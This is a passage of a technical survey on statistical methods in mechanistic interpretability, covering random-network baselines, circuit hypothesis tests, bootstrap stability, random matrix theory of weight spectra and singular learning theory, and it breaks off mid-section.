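With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, which is low enough to test a single claim at the 0.05 level. To test 144 heads with a Bonferroni correction, an analyst would need 2,879 random networks.

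They then ran this test on probes, using 100 random networks. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. A third experiment used Pythia 160M and a regression that predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. Méloux's group kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The last trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had improved the predictions, but much of the "map" was already in the embeddings.

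Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to try to distinguish examples with the right tokens highlighted from examples with the wrong ones highlighted. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared. The scores therefore depended on tokens having consistent vectors, but hardly at all on training.

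The features themselves differed between the random and trained networks, though the average description score does not reflect this. Most features in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens.

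### Random labels as a control for probes

Researchers who use probes faced this problem earlier. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) uses a control task that assigns each distinct word a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so "run" might always be labeled an adjective. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as probes that were small neural networks, and with higher selectivity.

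The control task rests on the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its method, which prompts the language model for the answer instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74% on a control task for parts of speech. That was only 20 points below its accuracy on the real task, although other tests suggested that the method was unusually selective. A representation that identifies each word contains enough information to look up an arbitrary label, so success on the control task need not mean that the probe is too powerful. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), suggested measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule then scores worse than one that finds the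 answer easily, even if both are equally accurate.

A control is most informative when it tests for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by about 0.27 on average on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

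### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) proposed five tests specifically for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. (This is a different Shi from the one who disputed Gröger's calibration.) They treat a circuit as a set of edges (connections) between heads and MLPs. An ideal circuit should do the task as well as the whole model, the model should lose the ability to do the task without the circuit, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges. The five tests include a strict test for each of these properties.

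For equivalence, Shi's group compare the circuit's score on a prompt with the model's and call the difference $\Delta$. The null hypothesis is that each is about equally likely to win:

$$H_0:\ \left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac12\right| < 0.1 .$$

For independence, they remove the circuit and test whether the rest of the model still does better on the prompts where the full model does better. They repeatedly shuffle one set of scores to estimate how strong an association would arise by chance. For minimality, they remove one edge at a time and measure the average change in the score. They compare this with the change from removing an edge added to the circuit at random, which should be useless, and apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

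Shi and colleagues applied these tests to six circuits. Two came from short programs that a compiler had turned into transformer weights, so the researchers knew the correct circuit in advance. The other four came from published work on trained models. Among these, the indirect-object circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of computer code.

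| Circuit | Where it is | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Synthetic transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No circuit from a trained model passed all three tests, and the two from GPT-2 failed all of them. About half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, could be removed without making the circuit match the model less closely.

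Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. In all three, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit can pass because there were too few data to find a fault. For example, a circuit that beats the model on only 30% of prompts, well outside the permitted range of 40% to 60%, would still pass a simple version of the equivalence test with 20 prompts about 89% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study errors of this kind. The Bonferroni correction also makes it easier for a circuit to pass, because it makes an unnecessary edge harder to detect. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that was always slightly worse than the model would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass.

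The other two tests compare the circuit with random ones, and the published circuits did much better on these. The induction and docstring circuits matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 30% of the model's edges, and the two GPT-2 circuits did better than random circuits containing 90%. Removing any of these four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, this was true for all but the docstring circuit.

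However, when Shi's group removed activations by replacing them with those from a similar prompt, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened for both GPT-2 circuits, but not when the group set the activations to zero. They conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the effect of removing it.

### How much a circuit changes with the data

Shi's group tested circuits that other people had found. One can also repeat the search and see whether it finds the same circuit. Most automatic searches use causal mediation analysis, which Judea Pearl and others developed to separate the routes by which a cause produces an effect. An epidemiologist might ask how much of a drug's effect on heart attacks comes from lowering blood pressure. No one can give a patient the drug while keeping their blood pressure exactly what it would have been without it, but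 patching does the equivalent in a network by replacing the activation an edge carries with the one from an altered prompt. The edge's score on a prompt is the resulting change in the output. Computing this for every edge and prompt is slow, so edge attribution patching estimates it by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient of the output. The estimate is accurate only if the output changes roughly in proportion to the activation.

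Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits found by this family of methods in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The tasks were the indirect-object task, the greater-than task and subject-verb agreement. Their main tool was the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. They drew 100 new datasets, each the same size as the original, by sampling prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They repeated the whole circuit search on each dataset. To measure the overlap between two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them.

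Circuits from the bootstrap had an average overlap of 0.56, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. The overlap was about 0.8 when the researchers instead paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones. Circuits from the bootstrap gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from paraphrased prompts. That comparison is not quite fair, because the 15% leaves out the verb-agreement task, whose prompts the researchers did not paraphrase, and errors on that task were high in at least one model. Circuits also varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2.

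Part of the variation comes from the network itself. Even when Méloux's group calculated edge scores exactly in GPT-2, an edge's score varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. With attribution patching, the variation was often larger than the average. Averaging over prompts reduces the variation, but the search then keeps some edges and discards others, so a small fluctuation can still produce a different circuit. Suppose two edges have true averages of 1.00 and 0.97, and each varies by about 0.5 between prompts. With 100 prompts, the weaker edge will have the higher measured average about a third of the time.

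The search settings mattered even more. On the greater-than task, two versions of one method produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the instruction-tuned Llama model. These circuits disagreed with the model on 20% and 19% of inputs, but shared only three edges. The circuits for the indirect-object task in this model had between 3 and 12 edges and gave the wrong answer on at least 69% of inputs, so we can infer little from their instability about how stable a good circuit would be.

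Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. They count every edge equally, so a circuit could miss this standard even if its most important edges are stable and only the less important ones change. They also point out that a circuit can be unstable because the sample is too small or because several circuits are equally good, and more prompts would fix only the first problem.

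### Several explanations for one network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it. If an experiment measures only the sum of two numbers, repeating it a million times will not reveal the two numbers. Earlier sections described the conditions under which data determine a sparse dictionary. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) lists every possibility in a network small enough to allow it, to find out whether data determine a circuit.

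Méloux's group studied a small network that had learned exclusive-or (1 when the inputs differ). It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. The group ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer on all inputs. They then searched for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total.

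They also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Many algorithms compute exclusive-or. One computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both are 1" and requires both to be true. Another checks separately for "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1". Researchers test whether a network uses a given algorithm with an interchange intervention. This test draws on the theory of causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a more detailed one. If the network uses the first algorithm, some group of neurons should encode "at least one input is 1". An analyst runs the network on (0,0) but gives those neurons the values they had for (1,1). Now "at least one" and "not both" are both true, so the network should output 1, although the right answer for each input alone is 0.

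Passing this demanding test for every such swap should be strong evidence. Méloux's group tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches to groups of neurons, including some for each algorithm.

Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training networks of fixed width on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which gives some reason to hope that networks that learn more tasks have fewer competing interpretations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 circuits in the last few layers reproduced the output.

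Four noisy input pairs are a weak test of a circuit, and many of the circuits may differ only in unimportant details. A language model has far more inputs on which a wrong circuit could fail. But choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one circuit in these experiments, and nobody can list all the circuits in a language model to count how many would pass the test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a simpler case to show how several circuits can fit the same behaviour and how interventions can distinguish them. Two neurons, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If an analyst sets everything outside the circuit to zero, then A alone, B alone and the two together all reproduce the network's behaviour. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. The analyst can test the circuits further by changing a neuron's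 value directly. With an input of 0, forcing A to 1 makes the network output 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both neurons predicts every result.

No circuit in this network has all three properties that Shi and colleagues want. The circuit with both neurons is not minimal, because either one could be removed. If the circuit is A alone, removing it leaves the behaviour intact, because the other neuron still produces it. Large networks often contain such backup routes, so a published circuit may fail these tests because of how the network is built and not because the researchers made a mistake.

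### What an intervention can establish

Pearl distinguished three kinds of causal question, and evidence that answers a weaker one does not answer a stronger one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme to sort claims about language models. Its main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
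|---|---|---|
| Association: activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: for one prompt that got past the model's refusal, a particular change would have restored it | The change would have worked in that run | The same change works on other prompts |

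By this standard, ablating a circuit on a set of prompts supports a claim about that ablation on those prompts, but it does not establish that the behaviour arises only in that circuit. A good automatic description of an SAE feature is even weaker evidence, since it only predicts when the feature is active.

Unlike a doctor, who cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it, an analyst can rerun the same prompt with one activation altered, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* treats such effects as exactly computable. Joshi and colleagues, who consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled examples, therefore seem too pessimistic about fully specified changes to a single run. Claims about concepts, such as what would have happened if the model had "recognised the request as harmful", are harder to verify because the analyst first has to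 know which change in the activations corresponds to the concept.

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow and the explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence, in order to work out which results will carry over to new conditions. They draw on causal representation learning, which studies when researchers can recover the separate causes behind data. One method trains a sparse autoencoder on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts, and under certain assumptions it provably recovers the concepts that vary. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method cannot separate them. A direction labelled "sentiment" might then fail on texts about a different topic, even if it did well in testing.

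Even a reliable effect does not establish what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. When researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that could produce the song without it. Ablations in language models are also hard to interpret, because later layers partly compensate for an ablated head, by an amount that varies with the input. Since many different roles could explain a drop in accuracy, the paper recommends stating what a component is supposed to compute and predicting which later activations should change and which should not.

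### Whether a random network is the right comparison

Heap and colleagues object to their own null model because a random network still acts on its input, for example by preserving or even amplifying the input's sparse structure, and an SAE may describe this effect correctly. Language is sparse before any network processes it, since most words are rare. In chess, where useful concepts need not be rare, earlier work found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Description scores also distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and the gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest Pythia models than in the largest.

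A finding can be true even if it also holds in a random network. A probe can read parts of speech from a random BERT because a word's identity is a good predictor of its part of speech, and the trained layers still contain that information. The comparison shows only that the finding is not evidence of something the network learned to compute. This doesn't undermine some claims, since a developer who wants a probe to detect a topic, for instance, may not care whether the information comes from the embeddings.

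Different claims need different null models. Randomising one block of layers tests whether that block matters, and a checkpoint from early in training can show whether a finding predates the ability it is supposed to explain. A fully random network is of little use for judging whether a circuit is faithful, because it cannot do the task and so has no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. The random circuits that Shi's group drew from the same trained model are a better comparison for that purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and argues that the checks require a manageable amount of computation for other work. Rotating the activations or shuffling the labels takes no retraining, and a bootstrap can often reuse stored activations.

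### Whether an explanation has to be unique

A pragmatic researcher might accept any explanation that lets them predict and control a network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and note that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They also describe a dispute over distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find directions that match the variables of an algorithm. Critics showed that interventions along these directions can activate normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the network works. Defenders replied that the method's explanations still allowed prediction and control.

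The comparison with mechanics holds only if the rival explanations give the same predictions about everything the user will go on to do. In the network with two copying neurons, the explanations "A does it" and "B does it" agree on every input, but a developer who accepts the first and deletes A to remove the behaviour will find that nothing has changed. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to predict the output. Safety work often aims to remove or disable something, so it matters whether an explanation covers every route. When the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, the researcher can report all those it doesn't rule out, much as pollsters report a margin of error.

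Explanations may instead be unique at a coarser level. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes, while the heads that carried it out changed. If this is common, researchers could treat the algorithm as the finding and the list of heads as incidental. In the exclusive-or network, however, two different algorithms each passed every interchange test.

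## Random matrix theory and the spectra of weights

Researchers usually have to build and measure a random network to find out what a method would report for one, but for a single weight matrix they can use a formula. Random matrix theory, which physicists developed in the 1950s to model the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei, predicts how strongly a large random matrix acts in different directions. Departures from this prediction show where training has changed the matrix, and researchers can find them without running the model. Attempts to judge the quality of a whole model in the same way have had mixed results.

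### The spectrum of pure noise

Take a weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, turned if necessary so that $N \ge M$, and form its correlation matrix

$$X = \frac{1}{N}W^\top W .$$

The $M$ eigenvalues of $X$ are its spectrum. If $v$ is an eigenvector of length one with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $\lVert Wv\rVert^2 = N\lambda$, so the eigenvalue measures how much $W$ stretches $v$. Many papers use the singular value of $W$, $\sqrt{N\lambda}$, which contains the same information. Rotating the inputs or outputs of $W$ does not change these values, so the spectrum does not depend on the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates.

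Suppose the entries of $W$ are independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $Q = N/M$ be the aspect ratio. In 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur showed that as the matrix grows, the histogram of eigenvalues approaches

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{Q}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)^2 .$$

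For a 4,000 by 1,000 matrix, with $Q = 4$ and $\sigma = 1$, the eigenvalues average 1 and spread by chance between 0.25 and 2.25. The largest fluctuates slightly around the upper edge, but noise would practically never produce an eigenvalue of 5. An analyst who finds one in a trained matrix can conclude that training put structure there.

The absence of outliers is weaker evidence that a weight matrix has no structure. Suppose the rows of $W$ vary more along one direction than along the others. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the law to activations, describes a threshold below which such a signal produces no outlier. In this example, the variance along the direction has to exceed $1 + 1/\sqrt{Q}$, or 1.5, to produce one. A direction with a variance of 1.4 is real structure, but its eigenvalue stays among the noise eigenvalues.

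### Heavy tails

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the spectra of trained image classifiers with this law. Small or old networks, such as LeNet5, mostly fitted it, apart from a few large eigenvalues well separated from the rest. In AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network they examined, the eigenvalues became gradually rarer far beyond the noise edge, a shape known as a heavy tail. Martin and Mahoney attribute this to the networks having learned correlations at every scale, which leaves no cutoff between signal and noise.

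They arranged the shapes they saw into five phases of training: random-like, bleeding-out, bulk+spikes, bulk-decay and heavy-tailed. A sixth phase, rank-collapse, is a failure in which a few huge eigenvalues dominate the matrix. In a small version of AlexNet, they moved the fully connected layers from random-like to heavy-tailed by reducing the batch size, the number of examples per training step, from 500 to 2. Accuracy on new data rose as the batch size shrank.

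To measure how heavy a tail is, they fit a power law,

$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha} \quad \text{for } \lambda_{\min} \le \lambda \le \lambda_{\max} .$$

A smaller exponent $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. Ignoring the upper limit, one in ten of the tail's eigenvalues is more than ten times $\lambda_{\min}$ if $\alpha = 2$, but only one in a thousand if $\alpha = 4$. The standard estimate from the $n$ eigenvalues in the tail is

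$$\hat\alpha_{\text{fit}} = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})},$$

and the software chooses the $\lambda_{\min}$ that gives the closest fit. Martin and Mahoney's theory predicts that better-trained networks have smaller exponents.

### Predicting quality from weights alone

Someone who downloads a model often has neither its training data nor a suitable test set, so a quality score that needs only the weights would be useful. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested several on published models, taking the accuracies from the models' public documentation. Their main score averages the exponent over the $L$ layers, weighted by the logarithm of each layer's largest eigenvalue:

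$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l \log \lambda_{\max,l} .$$

They measured success with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when a score ranks every pair of models correctly and −1 when it ranks every pair incorrectly. On four well-known series of image classifiers, the weighted exponent had a $\tau$ between 0.89 and 1, but the largest eigenvalue alone did just as well on three of the four.

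A broader survey covered 211 image classifiers in 27 series, each with one architecture and one dataset. The weighted exponent ordered the models in the expected direction in 24 series and beat the largest eigenvalue in 16. The results varied widely:

| Series and dataset | Models | Largest eigenvalue alone | Weighted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ImageNet-1K | 19 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| ShuffleNet, ImageNet-1K | 12 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
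| VGG, ImageNet-1K | 12 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| WRN, CIFAR-100 | 4 | −0.67 | 0.00 |
| SENet, CUB-200 (birds) | 6 | 0.87 | −0.20 |
| ResNet, CUB-200 (birds) | 6 | 1.00 | −0.33 |

On the bird photographs, the weighted exponent tended to rank worse models above better ones. The survey's overall averages leave out series like these, because Martin and colleagues included only series with at least five models and a correlation in the expected direction, though the supplement lists the failures. Several of the successful series also contain very few models, and a random ordering of four models would be correct one time in 24.

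The weighting caused a problem with language models. OpenAI's first GPT was trained on poorer data than GPT-2 small, yet its weighted score was lower, and therefore better, at 7.01 against 9.62, because many of its layers had abnormally small largest eigenvalues. The unweighted exponents were consistent with GPT-2 small being the better model, since some in GPT reached 12 while none in GPT-2 small exceeded 6. Among the three larger GPT-2 models, though, the average exponent barely changed with size, at 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81.

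*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) analysed about 150 models from a contest to predict how well networks would do on new data. Among models with the same number of layers, smaller exponents went with better accuracy, but in one of the two tasks the trend reversed when models of different depths were pooled. This is Simpson's paradox, and it can arise if, for example, deeper networks have both larger exponents and higher accuracy. The largest eigenvalue predicted accuracy across depths, but often predicted the wrong trend among networks of the same depth. A user can therefore rely on the exponent to compare training settings for one architecture, but not to compare architectures.

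Predicting a network's accuracy may not require a power law. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) fitted predictors to simple weight statistics from a collection of 120,000 image classifiers and reached an $R^2$ above 0.98. Unlike the exponent, these predictors had to be trained on networks of known accuracy, and the networks were much smaller than those in the survey.

### What might cause heavy tails

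The heavy tail in the spectra of these matrices comes from how the weights are arranged. The individual weights are not heavy-tailed, and shuffling them would largely remove the tail from the spectrum. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) uses this fact to reject the simplest explanation, that the entries are independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. It discusses two others. One is that training repeatedly multiplies the weights' deviations by random factors, a process that Harry Kesten showed in 1973 can produce heavy tails when it is close to instability. The other is that the correlations in the data are already heavy-tailed and pass into the weights. If so, the exponent partly measures the dataset, and comparing models trained on different data would be misleading.

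Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, try to explain the link with accuracy. They use the free energy, a standard Bayesian score that is low when a model, averaged over its possible last-layer weights, makes the training labels probable. (Singular learning theory approximates the same score by counting effective parameters.) Computing it normally takes the training data. Wilson's group prove that if the last layer fits the labels exactly, with the smallest weights that can do so, its spectrum is enough to compare models trained on the same data. For the best choice of one free setting, the score is

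$$F = \text{constant} + \frac12 \log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}} .$$

Four eigenvalues of 1 give a ratio of 1, the lowest possible. Three of 0.25 and one of 3.25 have the same arithmetic mean but give a ratio of 2.1. The formula therefore favours even spectra, which makes it an odd basis for explaining the success of heavy-tailed ones. The main theorem states that spectra following a particular heavy-tailed version of the Marchenko–Pastur law have a best degree of heaviness. At that optimum, increasing another parameter, $\kappa$, lowers the free energy further. Wilson and colleagues treat a larger $\kappa$ as a heavier tail, but the average eigenvalue is fixed at the optimum, so a lower free energy means the eigenvalues have become more even.

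Their experiments give the score moderate support. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 across a collection of image classifiers, −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. The score did not work for vision transformers or for networks that apply dropout (randomly silencing neurons during training) just before the last layer. It tracked the test error of individual models during training, with correlations above 0.92, but only after Wilson's group had fixed the free setting at the point where test error was lowest. When they set it from the weights alone at each step, the correlation for the image classifiers was poor.

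Some engineers already use the correlation to design training methods. *HTMuon* (2026) modifies the Muon optimiser to encourage heavier tails. If developers start training for a small exponent, the exponent will no longer be an independent sign of quality.

### Small singular values in language models

Random matrix theory can also help locate what a language model has learned. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared weight matrices from BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B with the noise prediction. In all three models, the matrices that form attention queries had clear outliers above its upper edge. The matrices that write attention's output to the residual stream were much closer to noise.

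To check whether the outliers reflect learning, they ran text through the models and found the main directions in which each layer's input activations vary. They then measured how closely each singular direction of the weights matched any of these activation directions. In an MLP matrix from BERT, the outliers had overlaps above 0.5, while directions within the noise range had much lower overlaps. For a random direction in that 768-dimensional space, the best overlap would be only about 0.12.

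BERT had outliers both below the lower edge and above the upper edge. In a square matrix, the lower edge is zero, so no singular value can fall below it. In a matrix with $Q = 4$, noise alone would give eigenvalues above about 0.25, so a value of 0.05 is evidence that training has suppressed the corresponding direction. Engineers who compress models usually discard the smallest singular values first, because this changes the matrix least.

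To test how removing singular values affects a model's predictions, Staats and colleagues ranked the singular values of each Pythia matrix by size and split them into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity a lot for every type. For the query, key and value matrices, the increase was smaller when they removed smaller singular values. In the two MLP matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing groups from the middle, possibly because a layer's output depends on the size of the activations as well as the weights. A direction that the matrix shrinks can still matter if the activations vary widely along it.

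Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from nearly all its matrices before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards caused a sharp drop. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on these small values, and warn that compressing a model after alignment training could undo the alignment. The comparison does not quite establish that fine-tuning relies on them, because a model that loses the values first can repair the damage during fine-tuning. The Pythia results also show that small values can matter without fine-tuning. The experiments did not include a safety behaviour such as refusal, so the warning about alignment is still a hypothesis, though it would be easy to test.

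### Fragile fits

A fitted exponent depends on how many eigenvalues are in the tail and where the tail starts. If the tail has 50 eigenvalues and the true exponent is 3, the standard error is about 0.28 by the usual formula, $(\alpha-1)/\sqrt{n}$. This is only a rough guide, because the formula treats the eigenvalues as independent and the starting point as known. Martin's group consider the estimate very good for exponents between 2 and 4, while *Diffract* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to new subject matter, gives the range as 1.5 to 3.5. In the survey of published models, 70 to 80% of nearly 10,000 matrices had exponents between 2 and 4. Much larger values may mean a power law is the wrong description, and Martin and Mahoney dropped layers with exponents of 8 or more from their contest averages.

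A good fit does not establish a power law, because other distributions can be hard to tell apart from one over the limited range of eigenvalues in a real matrix. Wilson's group reports that a distribution that eventually falls off exponentially, much faster than any power law, also fits the spectra of trained matrices well. This weakens arguments that rely on the exact form of the tail, such as the analogy with physical systems that have correlations at every scale. It matters less when the exponent is used as a rough warning sign, since values of 3 and 12 still indicate very different matrices.

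The noise prediction has fewer adjustable parts, but a matrix that looks like noise may still be essential. Staats's group trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights, and it reached 46% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 10%. Removing 80% of the total singular value from those two layers reduced it to guessing, because the later layers had learned to use those particular random weights. The same removal lowered a fully trained network's accuracy from 53.5% to 50%. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) uses the law to decide how much of a network to remove, but treats the division of a matrix into random noise and a simple signal as a modelling device, not as a description of trained networks.

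### Where structure is and what it means

The spectrum leaves out the directions that the eigenvalues belong to, so an eigenvalue of 5 would look the same whether its direction encoded surnames, a programming language or a memorised licence notice. If $R$ is any rotation, $W$ and $WR$ have identical spectra, but they respond to different inputs and can play different roles in a network. An analyst can get the directions from the weights by computing the singular vectors, but a list of 768 coordinates doesn't show what a direction represents. Staats and colleagues had to run text through the models even to show that the outlying directions matched patterns in the activations, and they did not identify what any of those directions represents.

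## Singular learning theory and the stages of training

The spectrum of a weight matrix can show which directions training has changed, but not how much the network's predictions depend on them. Singular learning theory starts from the predictions and measures how much room the weights have to move before the loss rises. This measurement gives the number of parameters a solution effectively uses. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian statistics in the 2000s. Since 2023, a group around the mathematician Daniel Murfet has used it to study how structures form inside a network during training, an approach known as developmental interpretability.

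### Why counting parameters fails

A model with more parameters can fit more noise, so a statistician who compares models of different sizes has to penalise the larger ones. The Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, charges the same amount for every parameter. Up to a factor of two, the score of a model with $d$ parameters is

$$nL + \frac{d}{2}\log n ,$$

where $L$ is its average loss on $n$ examples, and lower scores are better.

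The formula assumes that any small change to the parameters changes the predictions, but many changes to a neural network's parameters don't. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output the same. If the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming ones can take any value without affecting the output. Statisticians call a model singular if its parameters can vary in this way, and regular otherwise.

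Watanabe's replacement for the criterion starts from the free energy, the score that Wilson's group calculated for a network's last layer:

$$F_n = -\log \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

Here $L_n(w)$ is the average loss with weights $w$, and $\varphi$ is the prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The integral is the probability the model assigns to the data, averaged over the prior.

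A setting whose loss is $\varepsilon$ above the minimum has its contribution to the integral reduced by a factor of $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. Only settings within about $1/n$ of the minimum therefore matter. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Watanabe proved that for small $\varepsilon$

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\bigr)^{m-1} .$$

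The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. Substituting $1/n$ for $\varepsilon$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the expansion of the free energy,

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n ,$$

where $w^*$ is the best setting. In a regular model the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose radius in each of the $d$ directions grows as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so its volume grows as $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. Then $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, and the expansion becomes the Bayesian information criterion. In a singular model $\lambda$ can be much smaller. It also determines how well a Bayesian learner does on new data, because, as Levine explains, the learner's average excess error is about $\lambda/n$ if the model can represent the truth exactly.

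### Three small losses

The simplest regular loss is $w^2$. It stays below $\varepsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The loss $w^4$ is flatter at the bottom, and its interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$.

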